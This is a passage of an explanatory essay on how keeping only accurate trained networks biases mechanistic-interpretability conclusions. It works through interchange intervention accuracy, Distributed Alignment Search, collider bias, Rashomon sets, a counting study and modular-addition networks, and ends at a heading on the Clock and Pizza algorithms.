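# Keeping only accurate networks for interpretability analysis, and the selection bias that follows

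## What an accuracy filter is and how it can bias a conclusion

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks work on the inside. Engineers design the process that trains a network, but they do not write the steps the trained network uses to turn a question into an answer, and they almost never know what those steps are. Researchers try to recover them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as taking the network apart, proposing what each part does, and then testing the proposal.

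Much of this research uses small networks that the researchers train themselves, on tasks such as adding numbers or keeping track of a position. Because training involves chance, the same recipe can produce one network that solves the task and another that does not. Researchers therefore often train several networks, discard those that score below a threshold, and study the rest. This is an accuracy filter. The filter makes sense because a network that fails at addition is unlikely to show how networks add. But the remaining networks are a selected group, so a claim about how networks usually solve a task can depend on where the researcher set the threshold.

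### Training runs, accuracy and mechanisms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. Training changes them in many small steps, most of which lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. A training run produces one network from one random starting point. Its seed is the number that fixes the randomness, typically both the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Two runs with identical settings but different seeds produce different networks.

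Accuracy is the share of test questions that a network answers correctly. Loss is a finer measure. If two networks both reach 100% accuracy, but one gives the right answers a probability of 99% and the other 60%, the first has a lower loss. For language models, researchers often report perplexity, which rises and falls with the loss, so lower is better.

None of these scores reveals a network's mechanism, the internal procedure by which it turns inputs into outputs. Sharkey and colleagues mention that an image model may label elephants correctly by relying on the texture of the hide, where a person would rely on the shape. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained networks to read a series of symbols and then produce the same number of symbols in reply. Recurrent networks, which carry a running internal state from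 one symbol to the next, used a single count that went up during the input and down during the reply. Small transformers, which have access to the whole input at every step, reached the same accuracy by recomputing the count at each step. Such differences need not come from the architecture. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues for studying how training produces what researchers find, partly because even the broad mechanism varies widely in a variety of settings, which leads to different behaviour on unusual inputs.

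Researchers look for a mechanism in two main ways, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call "where-then-what" and "what-then-where" in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. In where-then-what, the researcher looks for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour on the task, and then tries to interpret the circuit's pieces. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree. In what-then-where, the researcher starts with a candidate algorithm, a human-readable procedure that might describe the mechanism, and searches the network for places that play the role of its intermediate steps. A candidate algorithm for recognising rectangles might detect edges, then right angles, and finally check that there are four right angles. There is no systematic method for choosing candidates, as Méloux and colleagues point out, so researchers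 usually try the ones they happen to think of.

### Testing a candidate algorithm by swapping internal states

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the standard test with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add x and y, remember the result, and then add z. If we take this as a candidate algorithm for the network, the hypothesis is that some location L inside it represents x + y.

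The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and copies the internal state at L, then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), overwrites L with the copied state, and lets the computation finish. If L holds the partial sum, the network should add 9 from the copied state to 3 from its own input and output 12. If L holds only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If L holds the whole sum, the output would be 15, and if L plays no part, it would still be 6. Without the intervention, all four networks give the correct answer to (1, 2, 3), so no test of accuracy can distinguish them.

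This kind of replacement, of part of a network's internal state on one input by the state it had on another, is an interchange intervention. The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such replacements after which the network answers as the candidate algorithm predicts. A slightly simplified version of the definition that Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use is

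$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)=C_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

Here b is the base input, such as (1, 2, 3), s is the source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and D is the collection of pairs tested. N is the network's answer to b after location L takes the state it has for s. C is the candidate algorithm's answer to b after its variable V (the partial sum) takes the value it has for s. The bracket is 1 when the two answers agree and 0 when they do not. If they agree on 180 of 200 pairs, the IIA is 90%. The location can be a combination of activity across many neurons rather than a particular set of neurons. A common method, Distributed Alignment Search, learns which combination comes closest to playing the variable's role.

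A perfect accuracy score does not guarantee a high IIA. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) contains a tiny network that computes a logical function correctly on all four possible inputs but has an IIA of 81.25%. The test replaces each of the candidate algorithm's two intermediate variables on each of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs, and 6 of those 32 replacements give the wrong result. Pîslar and colleagues found something similar in the language model GPT-2 small after fine-tuning it to add three numbers perfectly. Up to layer 4 the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 the model had finished the sum. In between, every candidate algorithm with a real intermediate step matched the model only part of the time. The only candidate that matched perfectly at every layer was the trivial one that sums all three numbers at once, and it fits because it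 makes no claim about intermediate steps. Low accuracy, however, usually does mean low IIA, because an inaccurate network rarely gives the output that a correct algorithm predicts.

### Where selection enters a study

The simplest form of selection is to drop the runs that score badly. In their counting study, Grant and colleagues trained five seeds for each condition and analysed only the networks with accuracy above 99%. In two of the transformer conditions, one seed fell short, and they dropped it without training a replacement. This removed a fifth of the sample in each of those conditions, and the four remaining networks provide little evidence about what an analysis of the dropped one would have shown.

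*Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of whether people can read a transformer's workings directly from its parameters, follows the same practice more carefully. Of eight language models that differed only in initial parameters and data order, five reached perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The study excluded those three based on perplexity alone, before measuring how legible any of the models were. It still lists all eight, and it explains that the filter is needed because a broken model can look deceptively easy to read.

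A loss cutoff selects a moment in training as well as a set of runs. Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to imitate logic gates, which are simple functions of zeros and ones such as AND and OR. They stopped training each network once its mean squared loss fell below n × 10⁻³, where n is the number of gates it had to learn. Every network in the analysis therefore performs about equally well. This helps in comparing them, but the analysis excludes any internal changes that would have come later in training.

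Selection can also happen before the runs that a paper reports. A researcher whose first attempts fail may change the learning rate, the width of the network or the length of training until the network solves the task, then publish only the settings that worked and leave the failures uncounted. This can bias a conclusion about mechanism, because the settings can affect which algorithm a network learns as well as how accurate it is. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock face. They found that small changes to the settings or the initial parameters led to qualitatively different algorithms, and that different algorithms reached perfect accuracy.

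Researchers can also tune networks directly for the internal features they want to find. Neuroscientists have trained recurrent networks to track their position from their own movements, hoping to produce units that resemble the brain's grid cells, which are nerve cells that become active at regularly spaced places. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete report that such networks almost always solve the task, but almost never develop grid-like units unless the researcher chooses and fine-tunes the training targets to produce them. An accuracy filter would have removed very few of these networks, so the selection came from the choice of targets.

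Finally, a researcher may keep a network only if its internals have the structure that the analysis requires, often in addition to filtering by accuracy. The main plot of one-layer transformers in Zhong and colleagues' paper shows only runs that reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples and whose representations of the input numbers formed circles. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers they trained counted as circular. They disclose the circularity requirement and include the plot without it in an appendix. Méloux and colleagues likewise omit networks for which they found no valid explanation from one main figure and report them in an appendix. A reader who looks only at these figures sees only the networks that the method could handle.

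### How a threshold changes the apparent share of a mechanism

Suppose a researcher trains 100 networks on one task. Sixty develop mechanism A and forty develop mechanism B, and the networks with B tend to be somewhat less accurate. A strict accuracy threshold passes 90% of the A networks and 30% of the B networks, which leaves 54 and 12. Someone who examines only these 66 networks finds mechanism A in 82% of them and may well report that B is a rare exception, even though 40% of the trained networks use it. A looser threshold that passes 95% of the A networks and 80% of the B networks leaves 57 and 32, and the apparent share of A falls to 64%.

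| Networks examined | With mechanism A | With mechanism B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 runs | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After the looser threshold | 57 | 32 | 64% |
| After the strict threshold | 54 | 12 | 82% |

The networks are the same in every row. The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule. Write S for a run's score, t for the threshold and m for a mechanism. Then

$$P(m \mid S \ge t)=\frac{P(S \ge t \mid m)\,P(m)}{\sum_{k}P(S \ge t \mid k)\,P(k)}$$

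where the sum in the denominator runs over all the mechanisms that training can produce. The strict threshold gives (0.90 × 0.60) / (0.90 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40), or 0.54 / 0.66.

With two mechanisms, the formula is easier to read as odds. The odds of A against B among the survivors equal the original odds multiplied by the ratio of A's pass rate to B's. The original odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The strict threshold passes A runs at three times the rate of B runs, so the odds rise to 4.5, or 54 to 12. Under the looser threshold, the ratio is only about 1.19 and the odds rise to about 1.78.

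The number of discarded runs is a poor guide to the size of the bias. If 60 runs use mechanism A and 40 use mechanism B, a filter that passes 10% of each group leaves six A runs and four B runs. The share of A is still 60%, though ten networks are a small sample from which to estimate it. A filter that removes only ten of the hundred runs can eliminate a mechanism completely if those ten are the only runs that have it. Measuring the bias requires the pass rate for each mechanism, which researchers can't calculate without examining the discarded networks. If they know only how many runs were discarded, they can at most put bounds on each mechanism's original share.

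The same reasoning covers averages. Let X be any quantity measured on a network, such as its IIA for some candidate algorithm, and let K equal 1 if the filter keeps the run and 0 if it does not. Then

$$E[X \mid K=1]-E[X]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X,K)}{P(K=1)}$$

If a quantity X is positively correlated with passing the accuracy filter, its average over the networks that pass is higher than its average over all trained networks. For a given covariance between X and passing, the gap grows as the filter keeps a smaller fraction of networks. The mean interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of accurate networks is therefore likely to be higher than the mean over all trained networks.

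Both calculations with mechanisms A and B assume that each run has one mechanism and that the researcher can identify it, which is sometimes doubtful. Zhong and colleagues found networks that run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel, and Méloux and colleagues found single networks in which more than one candidate algorithm reached an IIA of 100%. In such cases, the share of A depends on the rule for assigning labels as well as on the filter.

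### When the filter does no harm

An accuracy filter leaves each mechanism's share of the networks unchanged when every mechanism has the same pass rate. This may be a fair assumption if runs fail for an unrelated reason, such as a numerical fault that halts training. It is harder to defend if networks with one mechanism learn more slowly than others or reach a lower maximum score. *Through the Looking Glass* has a clear gap between good and bad runs, from a perplexity of 19.7 to 21.6. Any threshold within that gap keeps the same five models, so the researcher can't influence the result by moving the threshold within it. But the gap does not establish that the three excluded models have the same mechanisms as the five, and the study's own comparison suggests that they differ in more than perplexity.

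The filter is also harmless when the conclusion concerns only the networks that pass it. A conclusion's target population is the set of networks it is meant to describe, and the 100 runs support different answers for different target populations. A scientist who wants to know what a training method tends to produce needs the figure for all training runs, which is 60%. An engineer who will only use networks that pass a given test has good reason to ask instead how successful networks solve the task. The target population is then the successful runs, and 82% is a correct figure for the strict threshold.

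Even the narrower question requires an explicit threshold, because 66 networks "solve the task" under the strict rule and 89 do under the looser one. Many papers also claim that a particular network implements a particular mechanism, which doesn't require a population of networks. One well-analysed network is enough to show that a mechanism can occur. The problem arises when a paper generalises from one network, or from the networks that passed a filter, to networks in general.

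Large language models are even harder to sample from the target population. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) observes that, with some exceptions, the available models exist because of particular research or commercial interests, so they do not represent the range of models that training could produce. Researchers also rarely have copies of the same model trained from different seeds to compare. If they apply an explicit accuracy filter, they are narrowing a set of models that others have already selected.

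### How selection creates false associations

Besides changing how common a feature appears, an accuracy filter can make two unrelated features look connected, an effect known as Berkson's paradox or collider bias.

In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, two internal features, F and G, each occur in half the runs, independently of each other. So 25 runs have both, 25 have only F, 25 have only G and 25 have neither. If a network needs at least one of the two features to solve the task, the filter removes the 25 runs that have neither.

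| | With G | Without G | Share with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs with F | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| All runs without F | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Surviving runs with F | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Surviving runs without F | 25 | 0 | 100% |

Among the 75 surviving runs, every run that lacks F has G, compared with half of the runs that have F. The correlation between F and G was zero across all the runs but is −0.5 among the survivors. A researcher who saw only the survivors could easily conclude that F and G compete during training, or that networks develop G to make up for a missing F. Neither is true here, and including the discarded runs would have corrected the mistake.

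Epidemiologists call this problem collider bias. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, define a collider as a variable that two other variables influence, and warn against restricting an analysis to one value of it. In their simplified example of testing in the United Kingdom in early 2020, only health workers and people ill enough for hospital got a test. The data therefore included health workers with mild illness, but only seriously ill people from outside health care. Health workers would appear to have milder disease than other people, even if their disease was actually more severe. In an interpretability study, passing the accuracy threshold plays the same role as getting a test.

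The false association can be negative, positive or absent, depending on how the features combine to affect the chance of selection. Griffith and colleagues state the rule in terms of multiplication. Suppose that runs with neither feature pass 10% of the time and that each feature triples this chance, so runs with one feature pass 30% of the time and runs with both pass 90% of the time. With 100 runs of each type, the survivors number 10, 30, 30 and 90. G then occurs in 75% of the survivors with F and in 75% of those without it, so no association appears, although the share of runs with G has risen from 50% to 75%. If instead runs with both features pass 90% of the time and all others pass 10% of the time, G occurs in 90% of the survivors with F and in 50% of those without it, so each feature seems to make the other more likely. If the threshold is so strict that only runs with both features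 pass, it might look as if training always produces both.

A researcher who cares only about accurate networks can still draw wrong causal conclusions about them. Griffith and colleagues distinguish collider bias from the wider notion of selection bias because collider bias can make causal conclusions wrong even within the sample. For example, the researcher may correctly report that accurate networks without F always have G, but would be wrong to infer that removing F during training causes G to develop.

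### The Rashomon set and the width of the margin

Statisticians met a related difficulty when they tried to explain prediction models. Many models may fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different information, and the literature calls this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose performance lies within some margin of the best, or of a chosen benchmark. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as

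$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}: \text{loss}(f)\le \text{loss}(f_{\text{ref}})+\epsilon\}$$

where F is a class of models fixed in advance (all linear models, say), f_ref is the benchmark, the loss is the expected loss on new data, and ε is the margin. They use a benchmark because the best model in the class is generally unknown.

They then ask how much the models in this set rely on a given input variable. Their measure, model reliance, is a model's loss after the variable is scrambled divided by its loss before. A value of 1 means that scrambling left the loss unchanged, and a value of 2 means that the loss doubled. They call the range from the lowest to the highest value across the Rashomon set model class reliance, and describe it as roughly the range of explanations associated with well-performing models. If the highest value is low, no good model in the class relies much on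 the variable, and if the lowest value is high, all of them rely on it heavily.

The margin sets the width of this range. A larger ε keeps every model that a smaller one admitted and may add others, so the lowest value can only stay or fall and the highest can only stay or rise. Imagine a class of just four models, with the benchmark at a loss of 0.10:

| Model | Loss | Reliance on the variable |
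|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| Second model | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| Third model | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| Fourth model | 0.18 | 2.5 |

With a margin of 0.01, the range is 1.4 to 1.6, and an analyst would conclude that good models depend moderately on the variable. With a margin of 0.03, the range extends down to 1.1, so a good model can nearly ignore the variable. With a margin of 0.08, the range is 1.1 to 2.5. Loosening an accuracy threshold likewise increases the variety of mechanisms among the surviving networks. Fisher and colleagues also consider a version with an absolute limit on the loss instead of a margin, which is even closer to the filters used in interpretability research.

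A set of accurate models can support firm conclusions when the models' reliance on a variable falls within a narrow enough range. Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. They could not inspect how COMPAS works, so they examined the range of reliance among models that predicted its score relatively well. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. To reach this conclusion, they assumed that at least one good model in their class relies on these variables to the same degree as COMPAS does.

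Unlike a collection of surviving training runs, a Rashomon set contains every model in the class that performs well enough, whether or not any training method would find it. It gives a range of explanations but doesn't show how common each one is. Training many seeds gives frequencies, but only for the solutions that the chosen method reaches, and a small sample can miss the extremes. For neural networks, the full range is also hard to compute. Fisher and colleagues left its computation as an open problem for such complex classes, and *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) still described Rashomon sets as hard to compute for all but trivial model classes. Researchers who want to know how varied the mechanisms of accurate networks are therefore mostly have to train many networks and examine them.

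## Counting networks: why causal tests favour accurate models

An inaccurate network tends to have low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) even if the candidate algorithm describes its mechanism well, so researchers have a practical reason to discard such networks before analysing them. Grant and colleagues filtered networks by accuracy for this reason in their counting study. They also tracked some networks during training, before these reached the accuracy threshold, which gives a partial view of what the filter excludes.

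### The task and three candidate algorithms

The task comes from research on people whose language lacks explicit number words. The subject sees a quantity and has to reproduce it. In the network version, each sequence starts with a start symbol, followed by 1 to 20 demonstration symbols and a trigger symbol. The network must then produce one response symbol for each demonstration symbol, followed by an end symbol. No symbol stands for a number, so the network has to learn quantity from the structure of the sequences.

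The counting task has three versions. The Multi-Object task has three kinds of demonstration symbol and a separate response symbol. The Single-Object task has one demonstration symbol and one response symbol, and the Same-Object task uses a single symbol for both. For some transformers, Grant and colleagues added variable-length versions, in which each symbol in the demonstration phase has a 20% chance of being a filler that the network should ignore. Without fillers, a transformer could infer the quantity from the position of the trigger instead of counting.

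Grant and colleagues withheld the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 from training. They evaluated each network on 15 sequences for each of the 20 quantities, or 300 in all, and counted a response as correct only if every response symbol and the end symbol were right. Except for the training curves, all their analyses use networks trained to more than 99% accuracy. If the threshold applies to the 300 sequences together, a network can get at most two wrong. A network that always failed on 17 but got every other quantity right would score 95% and be excluded, so the filter also selects for generalisation to the withheld quantities.

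The three candidate algorithms all solve the task perfectly, but they store different things along the way:

| Candidate algorithm | What it stores after three demonstrations and one response | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | One count, now at 2 | When the count returns to 0 |
| Up-Up | Two counts, now at 3 and 1 | When the two counts are equal |
| Context-distributed | No running count; it adds +1, +1, +1 and −1 afresh at each step | When the sum reaches 0 |

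Up-Down and Up-Up also have a Phase variable, which records whether the sequence is still in the demonstration phase or has moved on to the responses.

### How Distributed Alignment Search works

To test a candidate, a researcher has to know which part of the network's state to swap. The obvious choice is a particular neuron or group of neurons, but this can fail even when the candidate is right. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) with a two-neuron example. The network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and computes whether both are true. Its neurons take the values

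$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four possible inputs.

Suppose the candidate algorithm stores each input separately, and a researcher guesses that the first neuron holds x₁. The base input is (false, true) and the source input is (true, true), so copying x₁ from the source should change the output to "true". But if the researcher copies only the first neuron, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still outputs "false". The candidate looks wrong, but only because the researcher chose the wrong location. The two neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the state back, copies the first coordinate from the source and then reapplies the rotation, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true"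 as predicted.

DAS searches for such a rotation automatically. In the counting study, h is the list of numbers that makes up a network's internal state at one step, and Q is a rotation matrix. The swap is

$$h^{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q\,h^{\text{base}} + D\,Q\,h^{\text{source}}\big)$$

Here D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that selects the coordinates to swap, and I is the identity matrix. The procedure rotates both states, takes the selected coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the mixture back. The network then continues from the new state. Grant and colleagues swapped half of the coordinates, or 64 of the 128 in their standard networks.

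The rotation Q is initially unknown. The researcher collects many pairs of sequences (10,000 in this study) and uses the candidate algorithm to predict the network's output after each swap. Gradient descent adjusts Q to bring the network's outputs closer to those predictions, while the network's parameters stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs not used in the search.

Suppose the base network has received one demonstration symbol and the trigger, and has produced one response. Its count should be 0, so the next symbol should be the end symbol. The source network has just received three demonstration symbols. If the researcher copies the Count variable from the source, Up-Down predicts three more responses and then the end symbol. If the researcher copies the Phase variable instead, the network should behave as if it were back in the demonstration phase. When both sequences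 are in the same phase, copying Phase should change nothing.

### What the accurate networks had learned

Individual neurons were a poor guide to how the recurrent networks counted. One small network had two neurons whose activity closely followed the count, but swapping both directly gave an IIA of only 0.399, and the resulting errors had no consistent pattern. DAS did much better, and in recurrent networks trained on the Multi-Object task, the Count and Phase variables of Up-Down had higher IIA than the two counts of Up-Up. This is the main evidence that these networks keep a single count.

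Recurrent networks trained on the Same-Object task aligned poorly with both algorithms, although they counted just as accurately. Grant and colleagues replaced the rotation, which requires the parts of the state that hold different variables to be at right angles, with a more flexible linear function that has no such requirement. This raised IIA for every recurrent architecture and variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) takes the idea further by describing DAS with any learnable invertible function.

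With a more flexible function, a high score is weaker evidence for a particular algorithm. The single count in Up-Down is the difference between the two counts in Up-Up, and all three variables aligned about equally well under the linear function. As a check, Grant and colleagues tried a fourth algorithm, which measures progress along a fixed interval. The linear function raised that algorithm's IIA too, but not to the level of Up-Down. They used only one seed on each of two tasks, so this is only modest evidence that the linear function can't make every algorithm fit.

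The transformers needed a different test, which replaced a network's whole state at the latest position with a state from another sequence. If a transformer carried a running count from one symbol to the next, this swap should change how many responses it gives. In transformers with position information, it mostly had no effect. They continued correctly with the original sequence in 96.4% of trials on the Multi-Object task and 94.9% on the variable-length version. These networks were therefore recomputing the answer from earlier symbols, though some may have relied partly on position when the task had no fillers. Transformers without position information used the sum of the +1 and −1 contributions in the table.

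The accuracy filter makes these results easier to interpret. The transformers were more than 99% accurate without any intervention, so ordinary mistakes are unlikely to account for most of the missing 3.6 and 5.1 percentage points. Poor counting also can't explain the low IIA of the Same-Object recurrent networks, so the cause must be either the candidate algorithms or the search for their variables.

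### How ordinary mistakes lower IIA

A recurrent network could work exactly like Up-Down except that its count can never go above 16. It would then give only 16 responses after 17 to 20 demonstration symbols. If all quantities from 1 to 20 were equally common, the network would be right 80% of the time, while Up-Down would always be right.

The first case is a swap that should change nothing, such as copying Phase between two sequences that are both in the demonstration phase. The network behaves as before and gets 80% of the sequences right. Up-Down predicts the correct reply every time, so the IIA is 80%.

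Suppose the researcher copies Count at the last demonstration symbol, and DAS has found the right coordinates. The source sequence then determines how many responses the network gives. When the source has 16 demonstration symbols or fewer, the network does what Up-Down predicts. For the other four quantities, it stops at 16 responses, so the prediction fails. The IIA is again 80%, even though the alignment is perfect.

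In a rough model, IIA is the network's accuracy multiplied by the share of swaps that work as the candidate says they should. This assumes that mistakes are independent of whether a swap works, and that a failed swap rarely gives the predicted answer by luck. Very different networks can then have the same score:

| Task accuracy | Swaps that work as the candidate predicts | Expected IIA |
|---|---|---|
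| 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 75% | 60% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% |

A researcher who measures an IIA of 60% without considering accuracy can't tell whether the candidate is wrong or the network is unreliable. The search may also have missed a good alignment. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretability at Scale* that this could easily explain a failure to find one, and they ran each search from three seeds and reported the best result. Selecting among searches on one network is easier to justify than selecting among networks, because the aim is to find the best alignment that the network allows.

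The filter removes one of these explanations for a low score. Grant and colleagues say they excluded networks below 99% accuracy to make the DAS results simpler to interpret. The networks in the original DAS experiments were perfectly accurate. In one experiment, the task was to decide whether two pairs of objects both contained identical objects or both contained different ones. A candidate that computed the two comparisons separately reached an IIA of 1.00. A second candidate, which stored only the identity of the first object, never got above 0.55, and chance is about 0.50. Because the network made no mistakes on the task, Geiger and colleagues had good grounds to reject the second candidate.

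Scoring whole replies makes small error rates matter more. A reply of ten responses and an end symbol has 11 symbols. If a network gets each one right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole reply right about 90% of the time (0.99¹¹). For 20 responses, the figure is 81%. To get 99% of whole replies right across all the quantities, a network must get about 99.9% of individual symbols right.

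This may also affect a finding about how the networks represent number. In a recurrent network with 128 coordinates, IIA declined fairly smoothly as the swapped quantities and the difference between them grew. Grant and colleagues took this as a sign that the count is graded, more like a position on a scale than a separate symbol for each number. The network counted almost perfectly without swaps, so poor counting does not explain the decline. But a larger count requires a longer reply, and a small chance of error at each symbol of the reply after a swap would lower the score for large counts even if the network represented every count equally precisely. This could account for part of the decline with size.

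### Why accuracy is not a strict ceiling

IIA can exceed accuracy. If the source sequences for the network with the capped count all have 16 demonstration symbols or fewer, every Count swap works and the IIA is 100%, though the network's accuracy is still 80%. The swap replaces a count the network would have got wrong with one it gets right. Wu and colleagues observed something like this in Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The task was to decide whether a price fell between two limits, and the model was right 85% of the time. Their two best candidates, which check the price against one or both limits, reached an IIA of 85% or more. They explain that a swap can occasionally put the model in a better state, but that task accuracy mostly limits IIA.

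The search itself can also raise IIA. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random, untrained parameters, which performed at chance on the pairs task. The search could not improve IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there were so many random structures to search through. An accuracy filter excludes untrained networks like these, so it offers some protection against misleading scores, both high and low.

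Even so, an inaccurate network can support useful comparisons. Alpaca's mistakes affected every candidate that Wu and colleagues tested, but two other candidates peaked at only about 0.72. A random rotation gave about 0.60 for those two, so their best scores were about halfway between that baseline and the model's accuracy of 0.85. A score of 0.85 is a strong result for a model that is right 85% of the time, though it would look mediocre beside a maximum of 1. A researcher who reports accuracy and a baseline alongside IIA can therefore learn something from networks that a 99% threshold would discard.

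Another solution is to choose a candidate that makes the same mistakes as the network. A version of Up-Down with a maximum count of 16 would predict the imaginary network's replies exactly and would have an IIA of 100% in both of the tests above. The 80% limit came from comparing a fallible network with an algorithm that never fails. An accuracy filter would have discarded this network, even though its mechanism is simple and the test could have identified it.

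### What the training curves show

Grant and colleagues did not apply the accuracy filter to their training curves. The curves are for gated recurrent units (GRUs), one of their two kinds of recurrent network, at several sizes on the Multi-Object task. Accuracy and the IIA of the Count variable began to rise from 0% at about the same point in training, and they levelled off at about the same time.

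They contrast this with a pattern in which IIA lags well behind accuracy, which would have suggested that the network first learned many separate solutions and only later unified them into one count. Because an accurate network can have a low IIA, the absence of a lag is evidence against that explanation. They read the curves as consistent with a bias towards simple, unified strategies early in training.

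The curves are much less informative about whether the count appeared before the network could use it. A network might track quantity internally but be unable to produce the right number of responses. Its accuracy would be near zero, and so would its IIA, because the test relies on correct replies. The two curves would still rise together. Detecting an earlier count would require a test that doesn't depend on the network's final answer, or a candidate that predicts its early mistakes.

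An earlier workshop paper, *Symbolic Variables in Distributed Networks That Count* (Grant et al., 2024), also suggests that the timing of the analysis matters. It reports that number representations can keep varying after the network consistently solves the task. A network that has just crossed a threshold may therefore differ from the same network later, even if its accuracy stays the same.

These curves can't replace data from the discarded runs either. A GRU at 80% accuracy on its way to 100% is in a temporary state, while a run that finishes training at 80% may have learned a different mechanism. The discarded runs were also transformers, not GRUs.

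### What the filter may have removed

Grant and colleagues dropped one of five transformer seeds in each of the variable-length Multi-Object and Same-Object tasks. One failure in five runs is weak evidence about how often training fails, because the exact 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%. Even when all five seeds succeed, the interval extends to 52%.

The number of exclusions also depends on the set-up. An earlier version of the study that Grant and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* used 20 coordinates by default instead of 128, and it lists more dropped seeds. Three were recurrent networks on the Same-Object task, and four were transformers on its variable-length version. In the published study, Grant and colleagues chose a 99% accuracy threshold partly because a 100% threshold would have removed half of the variable-length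 Same-Object models. They also cite small numerical problems in calculating accuracy.

Grant and colleagues do not report the mechanisms of the dropped seeds, but this matters little for some of their conclusions. The recurrent networks still show that a count can emerge without explicit number symbols. The argument about transformers rests partly on a proof that if each layer can advance a running state by only one step, a transformer needs at least as many layers as there are steps. The study's main transformers have two layers, so under that assumption none of them, including the dropped seeds, could have kept a running count over a long sequence.

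Claims about what transformers usually learn are more vulnerable to selection bias. If the score of 0.949 for the variable-length Multi-Object task is an average over four remaining seeds, including a fifth could give any average from 0.76 to 0.96. The filter may also have removed a particular kind of mechanism. Fillers make position an unreliable guide to quantity, so a transformer that still relied on position would make mistakes and fall below the threshold. Training on variable-length sequences would then appear to always prevent this strategy, because only the remaining seeds were examined. The dropped seeds could help settle this. If they relied on position, they should give too many responses when a sequence contains more fillers than usual, because the fillers push the trigger further along.

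## Modular addition: the networks behind the Clock and Pizza algorithms

The counting study dropped a few networks because they made mistakes, but some well-known plots in research on modular addition leave out networks that made no mistakes, because their internals did not have the expected shape. Researchers have published several conflicting accounts of how networks solve this task, so it matters which networks each account describes.

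Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number called the modulus. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. With a modulus of p, there are only p² possible pairs of inputs, so a researcher can test a network on all of them.

### The original finding: angles on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but did badly on the others until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

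The finished network represented each number as a point on a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. At a frequency of 1, the numbers run around the circle in order, like the hours on a clock. At a frequency of 14, each step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of the circle. To add a and b, the network adds their angles, using identities such as

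$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

It then gives each possible answer c a score, or logit, of cos(w(a + b − c)). The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct, and the network outputs the answer with the highest logit.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at a frequency of 14, but −0.990 at a frequency of 35. The network added up the scores from five frequencies, so only the correct answer had a high total. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the output, performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others instead, the loss fell by 70%.

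They confirmed the algorithm in four more networks trained with different seeds, each of which used three or four frequencies. All five networks generalised, so an accuracy filter would have removed none of them, but a sample of five can easily miss a less common mechanism.

### How the Clock and the Pizza work

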